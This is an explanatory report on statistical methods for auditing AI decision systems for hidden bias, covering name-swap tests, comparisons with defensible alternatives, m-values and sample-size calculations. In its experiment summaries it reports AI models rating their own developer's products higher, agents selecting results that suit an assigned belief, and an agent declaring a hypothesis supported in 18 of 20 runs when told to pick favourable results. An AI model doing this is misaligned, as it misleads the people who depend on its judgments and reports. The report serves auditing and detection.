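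The same line changed how often the models favoured each company. In one task, GPT-4o assigned "OpenAI" or "Google" to each item in a list of good and bad words. It favoured OpenAI in 98 percent of its answers when its instructions called it ChatGPT, and in 10 percent when they called it by the competing model's name. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of answers favouring Google over OpenAI fell from 85 to 44 percent.

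Word associations might not affect real decisions, so Lehr and colleagues ran another 11,520 queries on three business problems. The models rated job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, security software built on different AI models, and the safety of medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests. Gemini did so in 8, showed no significant preference in 3, and favoured the rival in 1.

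The researchers varied both the product and the identity because a preference for one product could otherwise have been an honest opinion of the products. When GPT-4o's instructions called it ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 out of 7 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When the instructions called it Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. The products hadn't changed, so the reversal must have come from the assigned identity.

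Most of the differences were small, often less than a quarter of a point, but a quarter of a point can easily decide a close call. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased had almost no effect. Both models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. However, a company whose assistant runs on a bidder's model could repeat the test cheaply.

### Decision models built on Chinese foundations

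Most of these tests need repeated runs to estimate how likely a system is to choose each option. A decision model directly gives other software a probability for each of a few answers, such as hiring or rejecting a candidate, so an auditor can see a shift in these probabilities even when the final decision stays the same.

In November 2026, the Australian website The Strategist published tests by Max Balafoutis, Alex Colville and Shelly Shih of AI models with a Chinese foundation. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, they found that these models tended not to choose job candidates whose interests included supporting independence for Xinjiang. When moderating a discussion board, the models were likely to remove jokes about President Xi Jinping. The pattern appeared even in products from Western companies that had built on a Chinese model, often Alibaba's Qwen.

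Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, measured a similar pattern with 496 matched pairs of requests. One request in each pair concerned China, and the other concerned a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The gap is how much more strongly a model favoured restricting the request about China than the other, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decision model | Built on Qwen | Gap |
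|---|---|---|
| d3 (vLLM Semantic Router) | Yes | +23.1 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 (Perplexity) | Yes | +16.0 |
| clef-flash (Cloudflare) | Yes | +15.8 |
| joey-1 (Base Labs) | Yes | +1.3 |
| Gemini Decision 1 (Google) | No | +5.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | No | −0.2 |

Leybovich works for Hirundo, which makes a patch for this problem and so benefits from large gaps. The paired requests are also less closely matched than pairs in which only the supplier's name changes. A request about a Chinese protest and one about a protest elsewhere differ in more than the country, and the Chinese one might deserve more caution. However, OpenAI's model showed almost no gap on the same pairs, so the requests are unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. Because joey-1 is also built on Qwen, its result is a reason to test each model individually.

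Auditors can also use paired tests to check whether a fix reduced bias. On a typical model, Hirundo's patch narrowed the gap in more than 400 of the 496 pairs and widened it in about 30 to 50.

### Choosing cases at the point of indifference

A slight preference can change a decision only if the other considerations nearly balance. Suppose the assistant favors A by odds of 1.5 to 1 when the bids are identical. Swapping the names then lowers the chance of winning for the bid that first carried A's name from 60 to 40 percent. If that bid would win 95 percent of the time with the names hidden, the swap lowers its chance only from about 97 to 93 percent. At 99 percent, the change is less than 1 point. An auditor who tests mostly clear cases could easily miss the bias.

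Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, prove a related result about a different bias, the tendency to cling to an earlier belief. In their model, an agent starts with a belief μ₀, and new evidence justifies a belief μ. The agent ends up with a mixture of the two:

belief after the evidence = w × μ₀ + (1 − w) × μ

The weight w is the bias. It is 0 for an agent that follows the evidence fully and 1 for an agent that ignores it. A tester can see only the agent's actions, not its beliefs, so the tester has to choose evidence for which those actions reveal w.

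Suppose a buyer thinks a new supplier has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and will switch to it if that estimate rises above 50 percent. To find out whether the buyer's bias is above or below 0.25, the tester should choose evidence that justifies an estimate of 60 percent. A buyer with a bias of exactly 0.25 would then reach 50 percent and be indifferent, while a less biased buyer would switch and a more biased one would not. Evidence that justifies 95 percent would be too strong for this test, because even a buyer with a bias of 0.5 would reach 57.5 percent and switch, and with evidence that justifies only 40 percent, nobody would switch.

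In general, to test whether w is above or below a threshold τ, the evidence should justify a belief of

μ = (μ* − τμ₀) / (1 − τ)

where μ* is the belief at which the agent is indifferent. A single decision then answers the question, provided the agent always takes the action it expects to be best. Getting the chance to show such evidence can take longer, because the tester in this model reports on real events under a rule that the agent knows. In the example, suitable evidence would appear in one round out of three on average. An auditor who writes test files has no such constraint and can put every case near the point of indifference.

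An auditor can test whether a language model favours a supplier by rerunning a choice between two bids with only the supplier names changed. The model's choices vary too much for one decision to show bias, so the auditor runs each version many times. The auditor first replaces the names with neutral labels and adjusts one bid's price until each bid wins about half the runs, then restores the names and measures how much the split changes.

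The auditor can also express the bias in money by lowering B's price until the AI favors neither supplier. If this takes a 2 percent discount, A's name is worth 2 percent of the contract price in those cases. A manager will find that figure easier to judge than a z of 5, but it applies only to close calls.

### What exchanging names can miss

A supplier's name may be a legitimate reason to choose it. If A has a well-earned reputation that the file doesn't mention, a competent buyer might also prefer A when the bids are otherwise identical. The auditor can partly control for reputation by adding each supplier's delivery record to the file, then swapping the names and leaving the records in place. If the assistant still prefers A's name, that preference needs some other justification.

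Swapping the names can also leave other clues to the bidder's identity in A's bid, such as its address, product codes or a familiar style of writing. If the assistant responds to those clues, it may keep favouring A's bid after the auditor has put B's name on it, and the test will understate the bias. Rozado saw signs of this problem. Removing the explicit gender field reduced the gap between men and women but did not eliminate it, probably because the candidates' names still indicated gender.

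Priyanshu and colleagues found that agents could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. With access to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost $175 more for wealthy users, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox. It usually opened the financial emails first, and the researchers suspect that the rest of the inbox weakened their effect. Hiding other attributes sometimes widened the gap. When the researchers blocked employment information, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. Blocking financial information removed most of the gap.

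Changing one detail may also change what a model assumes about details the file leaves out. *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes simulations in which changing a product's price altered a model's assumptions about the prices of competing products. Including more details in the file leaves fewer for the model to assume.

Artificial cases may not represent live ones. OpenAI said in response to the study of wealthy users that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. The objection is reasonable in principle, since GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared when Lehr and colleagues switched from the website to the programming interface. For the purchasing assistant, the auditor should use real files and the live instructions, and check that the unaltered files reproduce the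 original results. If A won 60 percent of those close calls in the archive but wins only 50 percent in the reruns, the test differs in some way from live use.

Swapping names, even perfectly, measures only the effect of the name. The assistant that prefers speed would pass this test, even though its preference helps A. To judge that preference, an auditor needs to know what other choices the assistant could have defended in the same cases.

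## Measuring each choice against the other defensible choices

Some decisions contain no single detail that an auditor could swap. Suppose the purchasing assistant also writes the scoring rules for each tender. It decides how many points a bid earns for price, speed and quality, which past orders count towards a supplier's record, and when a delivery counts as late. The rules don't mention either supplier, so swapping names changes nothing. But if A is usually faster, every extra point for speed helps A.

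The auditor can instead compare these rules with others the assistant could have written. The auditor collects 200 sets of rules for the same tender that a competent reviewer would accept, and calculates how large a lead each would give A over B. If 62 of the 200 would give A at least as large a lead as the assistant's own rules do, the assistant's rules rank in the top 31 percent, which is unremarkable. If they rank near the top third in tender after tender, luck is unlikely to be the explanation. Unlike a regression, this method needs no equation for how the assistant weighs each fact, but it does need plenty of acceptable alternatives.

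### Simulated electoral maps

The best-known use of this method is in detecting gerrymandering, which is drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In Pennsylvania's 2012 congressional elections, Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats with 48.8 percent of the vote. That result alone doesn't prove the map was rigged, because Democratic voters often cluster in cities, so even an impartial map might waste many of their votes. A fairer baseline than vote share is the range of results that other lawful maps would produce with the same voters in the same places.

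Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016) generated such maps by computer in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*. They started from Pennsylvania's actual map, which assigned about 9,000 voting precincts to 18 districts. At each step, the program picked a random precinct on the edge of a district and tried moving it into the neighbouring one. It kept the change only if every district was still in one piece, had no holes, was reasonably compact and had a nearly equal population. Each run took about a trillion steps.

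The researchers scored every map using votes from the 2012 presidential election. One score was the median district's Democratic share minus the average district's, which detects gerrymandering. For example, if Democrats have 45, 45, 45, 45 and 70 percent of the vote in five equal districts, they average 50 percent but win only one seat, and the median is 5 points below the average. The other score was how much the Democratic share varied between districts. In one run of about a trillion maps, the actual map had the highest variation.

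Each simulated map differs from the previous one by at most one precinct, so a trillion maps are not a trillion independent draws. Chikina and colleagues proved a formula that allows for this. If a share ε of the maps in the run score at least as badly as the starting map, the p-value is

p = √(2ε)

A map among the worst one in a million therefore has a p-value of 0.0014, not 0.000001. The formula works for a run of any length, provided the program is as likely to reverse a move as to make it. The researchers ran eight tests, using two scores and four definitions of compactness, and every p-value was below 0.0004.

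An expert witness used this work in a 2018 case where the court ruled Pennsylvania's map an unconstitutional gerrymander (Clark, Glenn and colleagues, 2025, *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*). The test shows only that a map is unusual. It can't show how many seats an impartial map would have given the Republicans, because even after a trillion steps the simulated maps still resembled the original.

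The choice of score has a large effect on what the test can find. Clark and colleagues deliberately drew biased maps of North Carolina, then applied a newer version of the test from *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (Chikina, Frieze and colleagues, 2019). The test caught 62 percent of the maps when they used the median-minus-average score both to bias the maps and to test them, but only 10 percent when they used the number of safe seats instead. Across five scores, the share caught ranged from 0.5 to 98 percent. Much of the difference is probably because the two weakest scores can take only a few values, so moving one precinct rarely changes them. An auditor of scoring rules should therefore measure A's lead in points rather than just record which supplier would win.

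The auditor should also choose the score before seeing how the assistant's rules rank. Chikina and colleagues already knew Pennsylvania's map when they designed their test, so they picked two simple, established scores to show that they hadn't searched for an incriminating one.

### AI analysts with opposing beliefs

Data analysis, like map drawing, offers many defensible choices, and AI agents can now try hundreds of them for little money. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent received a persona, a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration laws should be much tougher. With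 two opposing personas per question and 20 agents per persona, the experiment produced 160 reports. The experimenters told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result.

The agents' conclusions tended to match their personas anyway. For the immigration question, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey data. Each analysis estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 points on average, and those of the opposing agents by 2.0 points, or 72 percent of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries, which destroyed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare, the opposing agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

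These gaps include only reports that passed a methodological review by an AI agent running on a different company's model. The agent passed 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent). The researchers also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics review each report in a sample of 40, and a majority passed 31 of them (78 percent). Whether an analysis counts as defensible depends partly on who reviews it, because the human reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

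Because the agents logged all their work, Miao and colleagues could see where the bias entered. Each agent worked for ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged as they explored different methods. For example, an agent could measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or by how many arrive. Analyses of arrivals were more likely to find that immigration increases support for welfare, and pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using them. Choosing a main finding widened the gap further, because agents tended to pick a result that suited their persona better than their average result in the last round.

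The reasoning behind these choices was often reasonable. Two agents ran a simple regression and got almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent added controls for other differences between countries that might explain it. A statistician could defend either response, but an agent that questions only the results that conflict with its position will be biased.

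*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 4,946 runs on three datasets. The hypotheses concerned racial bias among football referees, the effect of AI assistance on programmers' speed, and the political views of people who watch a lot of television news. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the most eager one.

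Those figures overstate the effect of belief alone, because the eager persona had explicit instructions to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and not to mention this in the report. When the personas merely believed that the hypothesis was true or false, the difference was modest. Bertran and colleagues also used a stricter review, in which an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run. This narrowed the gap between the eager and sceptical personas but did not close it. The auditor passed 3,303 runs (67 percent), rejecting 57 percent of those from the eager persona and 21 percent of those from the sceptical one.

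Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave newer agents the same immigration survey and got a different result. Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but not their average estimates. The different result may partly be because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models each agent ran, which leaves out the bias from selecting a main finding. Miao and colleagues also reminded each agent of its perspective in every round. Whatever the reason, an auditor shouldn't assume that a system with a stated belief will produce biased results.

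Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents to pick out results that supported the hypothesis. One agent, Claude Code, then concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. Auditors should therefore score the final decision as well as the calculations behind it.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

To measure how unusual a reported result is, Miao and colleagues introduced the m-value, which is the share of defensible analyses of the same data whose result is at least as extreme as the one reported:

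m = 2 × min( P[T(A) ≤ t₀], P[T(A) ≥ t₀] )

Here t₀ is the reported result, A is a random draw from the defensible analyses, and T(A) is the result A gives. The formula takes the share of results on each side of the reported one and doubles the smaller share, since a result can be extreme in either direction. An m-value describes how results would vary if researchers kept the data and changed the analysis, whereas a p-value describes the variation expected from collecting new data and analysing it in the same way.

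If a researcher picked a defensible analysis at random, every m-value between 0 and 1 would be equally likely. An m-value below 0.05 would therefore occur 5 percent of the time.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value from a sample, with a method called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of three personas (pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral) and kept every model the agents fitted, not just the main findings. This produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed quality checks and review. To estimate the m-value of a reported result, they find the share of those analyses that fall above it and the share that fall below it, and double the smaller one. The set cost about $100 to generate, and researchers can reuse it to check other results on the same question.

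The defensible analyses disagreed widely. The middle 95 percent had z-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same set, 5 percent would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among statistically significant results, 40 percent of the human teams' analyses had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents'. Sampling error could not plausibly explain one human analysis's z-score of −12.2, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that about 3 percent of the agents' analyses were at least that extreme.

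Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. The pattern could also arise if people use different methods from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used, and an unusual method can give an unusual result even if nobody chose it for that reason. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so they provide much less evidence than 897 independent analyses would.

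### Combining choices that are not extreme

An m-value describes one result, but an auditor of the purchasing assistant has a series of tenders. The extension to many decisions below is this report's own derivation and uses Stouffer's method, a standard way of combining independent tests.

For each tender i, the auditor calculates a one-sided m-value:

mᵢ = share of defensible alternatives that serve the aim at least as much as the actual choice

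Two-sided m-values won't work here because they discard the direction. If one set of rules strongly favoured A and the next strongly favoured B, both would have small two-sided m-values and would seem to add up to strong evidence. With one-sided m-values, the two results cancel out.

The auditor then converts each m-value into a z-score:

zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − mᵢ)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A choice in the exact middle of the alternatives (m = 0.5) gets a z of 0, one in the top 31 percent gets 0.5, and one in the top 2.3 percent gets 2. If an unbiased assistant is equally likely to pick any of the defensible alternatives, its z-scores will average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of n independent scores then has a standard deviation of √n, so the auditor divides by that:

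Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

Without bias, Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the auditor can interpret it like any other z-score. If the choices lean towards the aim by an average of d standard deviations, the expected value of Z is d × √n. A lean of 0.5 gives these results:

| Decisions | Expected combined score | Probability of a score this high without bias |
|---|---|---|
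| 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.02% |

If the biased assistant's choices vary as much as an unbiased one's, only about one in eight will be in the top 5 percent of alternatives, compared with one in twenty without bias. The combined score is more sensitive than a count of these choices because it also uses all the mild leans.

The calculation needs a small correction when the auditor has only a sample of alternatives. If none of the 200 sampled sets of rules is as good for A as the assistant's, the estimated m-value is 0 and the z-score is infinite. To prevent this, the auditor can count the sampled sets that are better for A than the assistant's, add half the number of ties, add 0.5, and divide by 201.

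Dependence between decisions is a more serious problem, as it was when counting awards. A template reused for 25 tenders is one choice. Even weak dependence matters: if each pair of scores has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of Z over 25 decisions rises from 1 to 1.8. The probability that Z reaches 2.5 without bias is then about 9 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

Even an impartial buyer is also unlikely to choose at random among defensible options, because most buyers have habits. An assistant that always gives speed more points than usual would get a high combined score because its rules consistently help A, so this method can find the kind of general preference that name-swapping misses. The company would still have to decide whether it had a good reason to value speed, such as a history of late parts stopping the production line.

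### A biased set of alternatives

All these results depend on who generates the alternatives. Suppose the auditor asks the model behind the purchasing assistant to write the 200 alternative sets of rules. If the model overvalues speed, it will probably do so in the alternatives as well, and the assistant's own rules will land in the middle. The expected score is really

(lean of the system − lean of the alternatives) × √n

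If the assistant and the alternatives both lean towards A by 0.5 standard deviations, the expected score is zero however many tenders the auditor checks. If the assistant is unbiased but the alternatives lean towards B by 0.5, the assistant will appear to favour A, with an expected score of 3.5 after 50 tenders. In either case, checking more tenders would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

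Experts on electoral maps have argued about the same problem for years. *Recombination* (2019) warns that conclusions from simulated maps depend heavily on the sampling method. However, *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (2018) varied the thresholds and weights in its simulations and found that the results hardly changed. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (2019) helps explain the difference by describing earlier experiments in which some technical changes to the sampling had little effect on the extremes, but different interpretations of the legal requirements had a large effect.

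Getting those requirements wrong can ruin the comparison. According to *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses* (2022), most expert testimony before 2022 left out limits on splitting counties and towns between districts, so the simulated maps looked nothing like legal ones. The equivalent mistake for the purchasing assistant would be to include scoring rules that break the company's policies. Too many implausible alternatives can also hide a bias by making the actual choice look moderate. If they doubled the spread of A's lead, a lean of 0.5 standard deviations would become 0.25, and the expected score after 50 tenders would fall from 3.5 to 1.8.

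There is some evidence that AI-generated alternatives share tendencies. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's and Codex's methods resembled each other more than either agent's resembled those of human teams. On one measure of welfare attitudes, both agents' estimates also differed from the human ones in the same direction. But the agents differed in how often they found a significant positive effect of immigration, which appeared in 16 percent of Codex's analyses and 4 percent of Claude Code's, compared with about 19 percent of the human analyses. A researcher who reported such an effect would therefore look unusual compared with Claude Code's analyses but fairly ordinary compared with the other two sets.

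Miao and colleagues checked their baseline by rebuilding it with a different company's model. For 93 percent of the human analyses, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. This makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of one model, but two models with the same bias would also agree. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data.

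Alternatives can also be too similar because the instructions limit what agents vary. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) points out that Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, so the agents may have missed others. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents more freedom, about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions they recovered didn't fit their prepared categories. An auditor who asks only for different weights on price, speed and quality would similarly miss a bias in choosing which past orders count towards a supplier's record.

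As a safeguard, auditors can settle the alternatives before anyone knows whom they favour. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) did this for 324 finance papers, with one agent fixing the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran them. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) likewise screens the alternatives for validity before producing any estimates. An auditor of the purchasing assistant could have a reviewer approve the 200 sets of rules before anyone calculates A's lead under each. This stops people from choosing alternatives to suit a conclusion, but it doesn't remove a bias the generator already has.

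To deal with that, the auditor can use several sources of alternatives, such as models from different developers and buyers from other companies, and report the score against each. The auditor can also ask experienced buyers with no stake in either supplier to write rules for similar tenders, and score their choices against the same alternatives. If the alternatives lean towards B, the buyers' rules will also appear to favour A, so the auditor can subtract the buyers' average score from the assistant's. Subtracting adds noise, so with 50 tenders from the assistant and 50 from the buyers, a true lean of 0.5 gives an expected score of 2.5 instead of 3.5. It also works only if the buyers are impartial, which is doubtful if the assistant learned its preference for speed from their past decisions.

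## How many decisions a test needs

Every test described so far compares a surplus with what chance could produce. The surplus from a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. A long enough record will therefore reveal any constant bias, but detecting a small one may take more decisions than the company will ever make. Auditors can calculate in advance how many decisions a test needs.

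### The formula for a known baseline

Suppose an unbiased system chooses A with probability p, and a biased one chooses A with probability p + d. Over n independent decisions by the unbiased system, the share that go to A has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The auditor flags a system if A's share is more than z_α standard errors above p. For a false alarm rate of 5 percent, z_α is 1.645. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only bias towards A.

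A biased system's share will average p + d, but luck will sometimes push it below the threshold. To catch the bias 80 percent of the time, p + d has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, and this second number is z_β. The shift d must therefore cover both distances:

d = (z_α + z_β) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of decisions:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × p(1 − p) / d²

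With a baseline of one half, a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power, the test needs about 1.55 / d² decisions. The table also shows stricter false alarm rates.

| A's share rises from 50% to | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 155 | 250 | 390 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,000 | 1,550 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 6,300 | 9,700 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 25,100 | 38,600 |

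Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many decisions. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5 percent to one in a million takes only about five times as many, which helps an auditor who plans to make a serious accusation or test for many possible beneficiaries. Raising the power from 80 to 90 percent adds about 40 percent. These figures assume that the auditor looks at the results once, after all n decisions. A sequential test can often stop sooner.

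The formula is less accurate when the baseline is far from one half, because it uses the unbiased system's variance for the biased system too. *Sample sizes required*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, uses each system's own variance. Its example is a test to detect a rise in defective products from 10 to 20 percent, with 5 percent false alarms and 90 percent power. The simple formula gives 77 items, but NIST's gives 102, or 112 with a correction for counts being whole numbers.

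Uncertainty about the baseline is a more serious limit. Suppose A's bids are slightly better, so that an impartial assistant would give A 51 percent of the close calls, but the auditor assumes 50. With 15,500 close calls, the test will flag that impartial assistant 80 percent of the time, and a larger sample raises that rate. An auditor who can't defend the baseline to within a point or two shouldn't try to detect a bias of 1 point from the record alone.

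### How often real comparisons are too small

The same calculation applies to comparisons of AI models. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. The null hypothesis is that each model wins half the time. Lee's two-sided test, with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 90 percent power, requires about 2.63 / d² judgments, where d is the difference between a model's true win rate and one half.

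Lee looked at 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 judgments, not counting ties. In six pairs, the winner's share was within 10 points of one half. The median lead in those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgments to detect reliably. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, three of 15 pairs were this close. Their median lead was 3.7 points, which takes about 1,878 judgments to detect reliably. Tests typically have fewer judgments than these leads require, so a result of "no significant difference" often means only that the sample was too small.

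Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the observed lead into the formula. In one example, a model wins 56 percent of 50 judgments, and the formula gives a full study size of 731 judgments. But the standard error of a share from 50 judgments is about 7 points, so the true lead could easily be zero or 15 points. A pilot is more useful for estimating other quantities in the calculation, such as how often decisions flip in a paired test.

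### The cost of comparing two groups

An auditor without a known baseline must compare two measured rates, such as the selection rates of two groups of applicants, or A's win rates under the assistant and under human buyers. This takes about four times as many decisions in total. Each rate is based on half the decisions, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one rate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. Detecting a gap of 5 points around a rate of one half takes about 2,500 decisions instead of 620, and a gap of 1 point takes about 62,000.

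Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the general formula:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × ( σ₁²/q + σ₂²/(1 − q) ) / d²

Here q is the fraction of the sample that comes from the first group, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single decision in each group. For selection rates, each variance is p(1 − p), where p is that group's selection rate. If the variances are equal, the test needs the fewest decisions when half the sample comes from each group.

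An auditor who works from an archive can't choose how many applicants come from each group. If one group makes up 10 percent of applicants, the test needs 2.8 times as many applicants as it would with equal groups. Detecting a 5-point gap would then take about 6,900 applicants, 690 of them from the smaller group.

Singh and colleagues also let the auditor set a tolerance, so that the test flags only gaps larger than that amount. The test then has to distinguish the true gap from the tolerance instead of from zero. If the tolerance is 2 points and the true gap is 5, d in the formula is only 3 points, and the test again needs 2.8 times as many decisions.

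### Counting only the close calls

The purchasing assistant gave A 100 more awards than expected. That surplus is 6.3 standard deviations when measured over the 1,000 close calls, but only 2 when measured over all 10,000 awards, because the clear cases add noise without adding to the surplus.

An auditor who counts close calls separately needs a much shorter record. The bias is 1 point across all awards, which takes about 15,500 awards to detect. Among close calls it is 10 points, which takes 155 close calls to detect. Since one award in ten is a close call, the auditor needs about 1,550 awards. In general, if a fraction f of decisions are close calls and the bias affects only those, counting them separately shortens the necessary record by a factor of 1/f.

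Lee proves that if every type of case is about equally informative, no way of distributing the judgments does much better than sampling each type in proportion to how often it occurs. Concentrating on some types helps only when they hold most of the evidence. Lee found that in most chat comparisons, the types were about equally informative. When a bias is in close calls, however, those cases hold most of the evidence, so an auditor gains a lot by finding them.

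### Who decides which cases are close

The easiest way to find the close calls is to ask the assistant, but its answers could hide the bias. Suppose the assistant labels 200 of A's 600 close wins as clear. The auditor will then see 800 close calls, split 400 to 400. This can happen without any attempt to deceive. An assistant that gives too much weight to speed will rate a fast bid from A as clearly better than its rival, so the auditor won't count that decision as a close call.

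Even an unbiased model may be a poor judge of which cases are difficult. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had language models decide whether answers to reasoning questions were correct and rate the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated only weakly with the models' errors (0.18 to 0.31). The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may rate difficulty more accurately, but better ratings wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

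A better method is to have reviewers label the cases without seeing the suppliers' names or the assistant's choice. The auditor could also set a rule before counting any wins, such as calling a case close if the prices are within 3 percent of each other and the delivery dates are within five days.

Labelling errors unrelated to the supplier do less damage, because they weaken the test without creating a false result. If half the cases labelled close are actually clear, A's lean falls from 10 points to 5, and the auditor needs 620 labelled cases instead of 155. If the reviewers instead miss half of the close calls, the lean stays at 10 points and 155 labelled cases are still enough, but the auditor has to search twice as many awards to find them. In this example, either error raises the number of awards needed from about 1,550 to 3,100. Stricter labels are better if someone has to study each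 labelled case in detail, because they leave fewer cases to study.

### Savings from paired tests

Pairing cancels out the differences between cases, so a paired test can be much smaller. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives the sample size for McNemar's test. When the effect is small, the formula is approximately

number of pairs = (z_α + z_β)² × D / d²

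where D is the fraction of discordant pairs, meaning pairs in which the two versions produce different results, and d is the difference between the fractions that change in each direction.

Suppose the auditor exchanges the suppliers' names and a different bid wins in 10 percent of files. In 5.5 percent of files the change favours A's name, and in 4.5 percent it favours B's, so the net difference is 1 point. To detect this difference with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power, the auditor needs about 6,200 pairs. An unpaired comparison of two rates near one half would need about 62,000 decisions. Each pair requires two runs, so the paired test needs a tenth as many files and a fifth as many runs.

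Pairing saves runs because the 90 percent of files in which the result stays the same add no noise to the comparison. If the assistant decided by tossing a coin, half the pairs would be discordant. The auditor would then need 31,000 pairs, or 62,000 runs, which is as many as without pairing.

In the earlier test of 200 close calls, 32 percent of the pairs were discordant and the net difference was 20 percentage points. About 50 pairs would have given 80 percent power for an effect that large. The other 150 would let the auditor use a stricter false alarm rate or estimate the size of the bias more precisely.

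The gain from pairing depends on how similar the paired results are. In an example from Stata's manual with 100 pairs and success rates of 53 and 43 percent, the power is 35 percent if the correlation within pairs is 0.2 and 87 percent if it is 0.8.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise recommends comparing two AI models on the same questions. In one example, each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing the scores by question then cuts the variance by a third. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, while an unpaired analysis would need about 1,450 for each model.

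### Decisions that share a cause

All these numbers assume that decisions are independent. In practice, decisions often come in groups with a common cause, such as a batch of orders that uses one price list. The design effect is the factor by which this grouping raises the variance of a total or an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions in the same group. If ρ is 0, the decisions are unrelated and the design effect is 1. A group counts as one decision if ρ is 1, because every decision in it is the same.

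Suppose the 1,000 close calls came in 50 batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing 1,000 by 2.9 gives an effective sample size of about 345, so the record contains as much information as 345 independent decisions. The standard deviation of A's wins rises from 15.8 to 26.9, so 600 wins are 3.7 standard deviations above the baseline instead of 6.3. The probability of such a surplus without bias is about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 7 billion. That is still strong evidence, but an auditor planning a new test would need 450 close calls instead of 155.

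A correlation of 0.1 is not unusual. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on groups of students, reports that most correlations are between 0 and 0.20. Miller describes a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

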